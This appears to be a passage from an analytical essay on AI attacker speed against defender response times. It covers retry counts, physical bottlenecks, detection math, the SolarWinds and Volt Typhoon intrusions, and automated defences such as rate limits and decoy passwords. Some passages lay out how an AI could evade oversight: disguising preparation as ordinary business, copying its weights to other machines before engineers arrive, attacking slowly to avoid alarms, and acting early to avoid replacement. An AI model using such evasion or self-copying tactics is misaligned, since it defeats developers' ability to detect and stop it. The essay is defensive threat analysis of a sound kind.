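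Most of this argument doesn't apply to an attacker. A hospital may need years to adopt a new AI system because it has to train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal can start using one the same day. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They add that a biological attack would still require materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

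The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar point in a conversation with Narayanan, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She argued that replacing every job with AI would have to wait for the most cautious employers, while the first disaster needs only one reckless or malicious user. Slow adoption by most companies is therefore weak evidence about how many attempts a harmful AI could make.

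Narayanan thinks AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where mistakes can be expensive. An AI planning an unfamiliar physical operation would have the same problem, because its early attempts might teach it a lot but also use up money, materials and people's trust. Training in simulation could replace some of those attempts. Narayanan agrees that his case would be much weaker if skills learned in games and simulations carried over well to open-ended work.

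### Ways around the wait

An AI could avoid some delays by using machines that already exist. Amodei assumes that advanced AI will be able to control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and to order whatever materials it needs. It wouldn't need to spend two years building a chip factory if it could order from an existing one.

The order would still take at least 12 weeks, and other customers might be ahead of it. During the chip shortage, SIA (2022), the American chip industry's trade association, reported that factories had recently been running at over 95% of capacity. An AI that uses existing machines doesn't have to wait for them to be built, but it still has to wait for them to do the work. Using existing machines therefore helps much more when they work quickly, as a printer or a drone does, though an AI that took over someone else's drone would risk the owner noticing.

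An AI that pays or persuades people can use their hands, vehicles and keys. Amodei compares an AI directing laboratory workers to a professor telling graduate students which experiments to run. Such an AI could write everyone's instructions in seconds, answer questions at any hour and keep dozens of projects going, but the workers would still need to travel, sleep and wait for their cultures to grow. If a job took one person a day, an AI could hire 100 people and get 100 jobs done that day, but any job that depended on their results couldn't start until the next day.

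An AI with enough equipment can make up for much of the slowness of physical experiments by running them in parallel. For example, it might have to find the right setting among 10,000 positions on a scale, using experiments that each take three days and show only whether the setting tried was too high or too low. If the AI runs one experiment at a time and halves the range with each, it needs up to 14 experiments, or 42 days. If it runs nine at once, spaced evenly across the remaining range, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so it needs only four rounds, or 12 days.

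The faster method saves time by using more equipment, and it takes 36 experiments instead of 14. It works only because the AI can learn from one round before it designs the next. If each experiment took two weeks, even a million running at once would produce no results inside the window. Parallel experiments can also share a mistake, so an AI that misunderstood how its equipment worked might fail in all nine at once and lose three days before it found out.

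An AI could best avoid the wait by doing the slow work before the response window opens. Ordering common parts, renting a warehouse and hiring staff can all look like ordinary business. If nobody notices the preparation, a plan that took six months to set up may need only an hour for its final step. The formula would then give 288 attempts in 12 days instead of none.

The AI can make all 288 attempts only if it has enough supplies. Suppose it has prepared ten sets of equipment, each attempt uses up one set, and a new set takes five days to arrive. It can make ten attempts in the first ten hours and two more as new sets arrive, for a total of 12, and working faster wouldn't raise that total.

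A stockpile can also repeat the same mistake. The ransomware agent could rewrite its login method within seconds of diagnosing the fault. If all ten sets of equipment had the same faulty part, the AI could diagnose the fault just as quickly but would still have to wait for replacements. Preparing ten different designs would give it more retries that had a chance of working, but it would have to pay for nine designs it might never use.

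Long preparation also gives people more chances to discover the plan. If they have a 10% chance of noticing it in any given month, a six-month preparation has a 53% chance of staying hidden. A patient AI might accept that risk, but one that expected its developers to replace it soon might have to start with fewer supplies.

### How fast AI-directed industry could grow

If AI made industry grow much faster, it could shorten many of the times in the table. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of this growth. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology, robot factories and the machines that supply them could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year. In the third stage, tiny machines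 that build structures at very small scales could multiply faster still.

The first two stages would hardly change what an AI could build in 12 days. If "a few years" means five, tenfold growth over that period comes to about 1.5% in 12 days. An industry that doubles every year grows by 2.3% in 12 days. Growth would matter much more between one response window and the next, because an AI with access to larger factories could build up larger stocks before it began.

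These estimates are speculative, and some readers think they are too low. In the LessWrong discussion of *The industrial explosion*, one reader objects to using the growth rates of living things as an upper limit, because engineers might improve on biology. Another relays researcher David Manheim's concern that the best workers may be many times better than average, so AI could improve output more than the calculation allows. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss limits from natural resources and the case for industry that doubles every week. Industry growing at that rate would more than triple in 12 days.

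Hanson also expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, but he considers it a myth that faster minds would be a main cause. He bases his estimate partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and even very fast emulations would have to wait for the factories.

If AI systems controlled factories that doubled every week, people would probably struggle to stop them within 12 days. An AI with its own industry would therefore be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with retries.

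### Physical delays for defenders

Defenders also have to wait for physical work. As OpenAI found in July, a developer can overlook a running model even on computers it controls. Finding one on other people's computers would be much harder. Investigators might need a court order, the building's address and someone with a key to the right room.

The model could copy itself over the network while engineers were on their way to the building. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is a terabyte in size and takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the engineers needed four hours to get there, the model could send 18 copies in that time.

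But each copy would need somewhere to run. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Because new chips take at least 12 weeks to make, the AI couldn't increase the number of suitable computers during a 12-day window. It would have to rent or break into existing machines. Defenders who knew where those machines were could search them in advance or arrange to cut their power remotely.

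Defenders can also lengthen an attacker's physical steps without speeding up their own. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for sensitive laboratory materials and tracking who has access to dangerous ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues more generally that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system itself. If a supplier took three days to check certain orders, a two-day delivery would take five days. In 12 days, an attacker could then receive only two deliveries one after another instead of six, however fast the AI was. Honest customers would wait longer too, so such checks make most sense for things few people need in a hurry.

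Slow manufacturing also makes damage last longer. An AI that wrecked a chip factory might not have time for a second attempt, but the owners could need two years to replace the factory.

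## Failed attempts as alarms, and defences that respond automatically

Any failed attempt may set off an alarm, so even an attacker who never waits for a delivery can run out of attempts. The basic count divides a fixed response window by the time each attempt takes, as if people would notice at the same moment however often the attacker tried.

### Counting attempts when failures raise alarms

Suppose people have the same chance *d* of noticing each attempt. On average, the attacker makes 1 ÷ *d* attempts up to and including the first one they notice. If they then need time *r* to stop the activity, and each attempt takes time *a*, the attacker fits in about *r* ÷ *a* more. The expected total is

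attempts ≈ 1 ÷ *d* + *r* ÷ *a*.

If *d* is 0.1, the first term is ten. A 24-hour response adds 48 attempts if each takes 30 minutes, for a total of 58, or 480 attempts if each takes 3 minutes, for a total of 490. An automatic response that takes 3 minutes adds only one 3-minute attempt, which reduces the total from 490 to 11.

Speed increases only the second term. On average, an attacker who works ten times as fast still makes ten attempts before anyone notices, but the alarm comes after half an hour instead of five hours.

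This table gives the expected number of three-minute attempts:

| Chance of noticing each attempt | 24-hour response | 30-minute response | 3-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 482 | 12 | 3 |
| 10% | 490 | 20 | 11 |
| 1% | 580 | 110 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1,480 | 1,010 | 1,001 |

Raising *d* from 10% to 50% removes nearly three quarters of the attempts if the team's response is automatic, but almost none if the team takes a day to respond.

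The attacker's odds of success change even more than the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and *d* is 10%. If the response takes 24 hours, the attacker eventually succeeds 44% of the time with 30-minute attempts and 99% of the time with 3-minute attempts. With the automatic response, the faster attacker succeeds about 10% of the time.

Sometimes people notice after a fixed time *t*, regardless of how many attempts the attacker has made. A company might review its logs once a day, or hear from the police that its files are for sale. The number of attempts is then (*t* + *r*) ÷ *a*, which rises in proportion to the attacker's speed. If people notice after 12 hours and take another 24 to respond, the attacker gets 72 attempts at 30 minutes each or 720 at 3 minutes. If nobody can see the failures, *d* is zero and the formula sets no limit. The attacker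 can continue until it succeeds, runs out of money or loses its opportunity for some other reason.

The formula also assumes that each attempt gives defenders an independent chance to notice the attack, which is often wrong. A detector that doesn't recognise a method the first time will probably miss it the fiftieth time too. An average *d* of 10% could mean that one method in ten always sets off the alarm and the other nine never do. An attacker who kept using one of those nine would then go undetected, while one who kept changing methods would soon pick the one that sets off the alarm. Changing methods can therefore alert defenders to an attack, although Boyd's theory suggests it can also confuse defenders who already know about one.

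### Recorded failures that nobody notices

Software may record a failure that no person notices. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this gap in a simulation of a very large technology company, based on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulation had 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Simple rules that matched known bad patterns flagged 73% of the attacks but also raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the rules found 1% of the attacks. If each attack counts as one attempt, an attacker would make 1.4 attempts on average before the software flagged one, but 100 before an analyst with limited time saw one.

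Combining weak signals about connected people and machines worked far better. One such method found 65% of the attacks with one false alarm a day. But the simulated company logged everything, which real companies rarely do. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had staged attacks, Canale's methods found the testers' activity only once within the allowed number of false alarms.

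AI can also check alerts before people see them. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent kept 461 of 475 real incidents and correctly dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms. At those rates, the company in the earlier example, which had 1,010 alerts a day, ten of them real, would have about 276 left to check. Checking them in a working day would take six people instead of 21, but the company had only five analysts.

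Decoys can raise *d* with very few false alarms. The SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, which summarises a panel discussion of the Hugging Face attack, recommends "honey tokens", such as fake passwords that no honest employee has any reason to use. If one in ten of the passwords an intruder could find were fake, each attempt with a found password would have a 10% chance of raising an alarm, and that alarm would almost certainly be real.

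### Two campaigns that avoided alarms

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service spent more than a year on its attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. SolarWinds dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021), but its chief executive gave a date as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In October 2019 the intruders added test code to a release of Orion to see whether they could change the software without setting off alarms. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) calls this a "dry run".

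The intruders waited until 20 February 2020 to start inserting a backdoor, a hidden way into any computer running the software. Nearly 18,000 customers received it in updates. FireEye's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (2021) reports that the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks. The intruders then used it against only a small group of valuable targets, including federal agencies, and in June they removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

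Some customers did see signs of trouble. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes two requests for help that the company now thinks may have been related to the attack. SolarWinds investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but didn't find the backdoor in either case. FireEye, a security company, detected intruders in its own network in November 2020. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, 465 days after the September 2019 break-in.

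A Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon has stayed hidden for longer. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and others, reports that the group kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims include energy, water, transport and communications organisations. CISA thinks the group wants to be able to disrupt them during a crisis or war.

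Volt Typhoon did very little once it had working accounts. In one network it probably copied the database of scrambled passwords from three servers over four years, and in another it copied the database twice in nine months. It used tools already installed on the victims' computers and deleted selected log entries. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would look odd.

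### Whether patience yields more attempts than speed

Patience gave both groups more time but not many attempts. SolarWinds' investigation describes one trial and one real backdoor, about four months apart. Volt Typhoon's three copies in four years are as many attempts as an agent with a three-minute attempt time makes in nine minutes. But the intruders mostly got what they wanted, so they had little need to retry. (These are also famous cases because they worked for so long. Patient intruders who gave themselves away in the first week get much less attention.)

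Whether a fast or a patient attacker gets more attempts depends on how quickly the defenders respond. A fast attacker might make an attempt every three minutes, each with a 10% chance of alerting someone, while a patient one makes a single careful attempt each day. If the defenders take 24 hours to respond, the fast attacker gets 490 attempts. To match that, the patient attacker would need roughly 16 months and a chance of being noticed of about 0.2% per attempt. If the defenders respond automatically in three minutes, the fast attacker gets only 11 attempts, while a patient attacker with a 1% chance of being noticed per attempt would get about 100, spread over more than three months.

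Automatic defences therefore give attackers a reason to slow down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not try to. The SANS panel said they were noisy because nobody had told them to be stealthy, and advised companies to rehearse for a quiet version of the attack.

An attacker can also work slowly on the victim's network and quickly on its own computers. CISA thinks Volt Typhoon worked out the scrambled passwords on its own computers, where it could make any number of guesses without alerting the victim. An AI could likewise connect to the victim's network once a month and spend the rest of the time testing its next move on private copies of the same software. Its speed would then improve its attempts without increasing the number the victim could see.

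### Responses agreed in advance

People can remove most of the decision time by choosing a response in advance. The exchange that paused trading for five seconds in 2010 had done this, and in *Internet Quarantine*'s simulations the fastest worms spread too quickly for people to choose a response after the outbreak began.

Rate limits are the simplest such response, and they work without anyone recognising an attack. If a server locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, nobody can make more than about 20 guesses an hour on that account. The ransomware agent, which took 42 seconds per login attempt, could otherwise have made 85 an hour, and the limit would be the same for an agent a thousand times faster. The inconvenience to users is small, since an employee who forgets a password waits 15 minutes.

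An automatic defence can suspend an account very quickly once triggered. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026) describes a prototype that rates how risky each session on a university's system looks and responds automatically. Its developers estimate that locking an account would take less than a second even on a real network, though they tested it on only one machine.

Interpreting alerts takes longer, even for a computer. Microsoft reports that during an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, its Defender software cut an infected computer off from the network 128 seconds after the first alert. The software spent 102 of those seconds connecting the alerts and choosing a response, 14 starting the procedure and 12 carrying it out. An attacker who needed three minutes per attempt would not have finished one in that time. However, Microsoft sells the software and chose the case.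 The 128 seconds also leave out anything that happened before the first alert, and Microsoft's timeline suggests that the user may have opened the malicious file up to 53 minutes earlier.

Software can also interpret an alert quickly but wrongly. When Canale let a language model close alerts in his simulation, it took a median of 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert and removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. The model did better when fixed rules limited which alerts it could close and sent the most serious ones straight to analysts. In three simulations with those rules, it dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge, though in three more it dismissed four.

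Stopping one account may not stop the attacker. In another case that Microsoft describes, Defender blocked an account that intruders were using to encrypt a company's computers. Later the same day the intruders tried again through other stolen accounts, and Defender blocked those too. If each account allows 11 attempts before the software suspends it, an intruder with five accounts gets 55. The response also needs to remove the attacker's way of getting new accounts.

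AI models can choose the response themselves, but those tested in *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) acted too readily. Barnes let four models isolate computers, block websites and reset accounts during 40 simulated attacks each. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of the simulations, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was the fastest, usually acting at about the fourth of 15 steps, and made mistakes most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually waited until about the eleventh step and made them least often. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may act less hastily. The results still suggest that responding faster leads to more mistakes, at least when the extra time would be used to gather evidence.

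### The faulty update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how much harm a fast defence can do even without an attacker. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company changes its security software in two ways. It tests new versions of the program extensively, then installs them on its own computers, then releases them to a few early customers. Everyone else can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates that help the program recognise new kinds of attack go out much faster, because customers could be attacked during a gradual release.

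The faulty update was one of these fast ones. An automatic checker should have rejected it but had a bug. CrowdStrike trusted the checker, and earlier updates of the same type had worked, so it released the update to customers' computers around the world at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, more than eight million computers had crashed, or about 100,000 a minute. Television stations went off air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July.

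CrowdStrike promised to release future updates of this kind in stages. If it had sent the faulty one to 1% of computers first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. But staging also delays protection for the other 99%. If the first stage lasts an hour, an attacker using the new method has time for 20 more three-minute attempts against them. The delay seems worthwhile for most attacks, because few do as much damage as the faulty update did.

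### False alarms in war

Automatic responses could do far more harm if they controlled weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to fire back. He told them the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

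In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the American think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asks what an automatic system would have done in Petrov's place. His answer is "Whatever it was programmed to do." In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. The satellite system was new, ground radars had detected nothing, and a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Even so, Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even.

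A program could have made one of those checks. If its designers had required the satellites and radars to agree, it would not have reported an attack that night. It is harder to write a rule in advance that recognises when an attack makes no strategic sense. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggests that today's language models might be able to reason about that too. They might, but nobody has a record of real missile attacks to test them on.

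Human approval doesn't always prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on only 11 targets but shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first case, the software misidentified a British jet as a missile, and the operator accepted the identification and approved the shot. In the second, an operator responding to a false missile warning switched a battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it would then fire by itself. Scharre argues that people still limited the damage, because they could stop the batteries after each mistake. A fully automatic version might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles.

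His larger worry is a "flash war", in which opposing automated forces react to each other so quickly that a small clash escalates before anyone can intervene. His 2018 Foreign Policy article, *A Million Mistakes a Second*, compares this with flash crashes in the stock market. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt two armies that way. Each side also has a reason to speed up when the other does, even if doing so makes it trust its own machines less.

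Flash war remains a conjecture. Scharre notes that navies and armies have had missile defences that can fire automatically since at least the 1980s, but have rarely used them in that mode. The comparison is also of limited relevance to computer security, where most automatic responses affect only the defender's own machines. Disconnecting one's own server, for example, can't provoke the other side's weapons. The risk of escalation becomes serious when a program strikes back at the apparent source of an attack, because it may hit the wrong computers.

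### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

Attackers can tolerate far more mistakes than defenders. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* makes this argument about the agents' roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed with little consequence for them. A company that wrongly blocks its own customers or staff can create a new emergency. Defenders therefore hesitate, which gives a fast attacker time to make more attempts.

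The usual reply is to automate the actions that do little harm when they are wrong. If a mistaken response costs *C* and a correct one prevents a loss of *B*, responding is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If a correct response prevents a loss of $50,000, disconnecting one employee's laptop for an hour, at a cost of perhaps $100, is worthwhile if at least one alarm in 500 is real. Shutting down the whole ordering system for a day might cost $500,000, so the chance that the alarm is real would have to be about 91%. In the company where one alert in a hundred was real, software could reasonably disconnect laptops by itself, but not shut down the ordering system.

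Recorded Future sells automated security tools, but it too would leave the most disruptive decisions to people. It recommends automation where delay does serious harm and errors are limited or reversible. Microsoft designed Defender's isolation of computers with similar limits. The isolation affects only the machines involved and expires after a set time, and staff can end it at any time. Microsoft also says that the software acts only when its expected accuracy reaches 99%.

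An automatic response can do harm even if it can be undone. A hospital can reconnect a computer after an hour, but a doctor may have needed it in the meantime. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little over an hour, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Small mistakes can also add up. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute that, under some conditions, an attacker could use the software's automatic responses to disable all of a company's accounts. A company could reduce that risk by limiting how many accounts the software may suspend before a person has to approve more.
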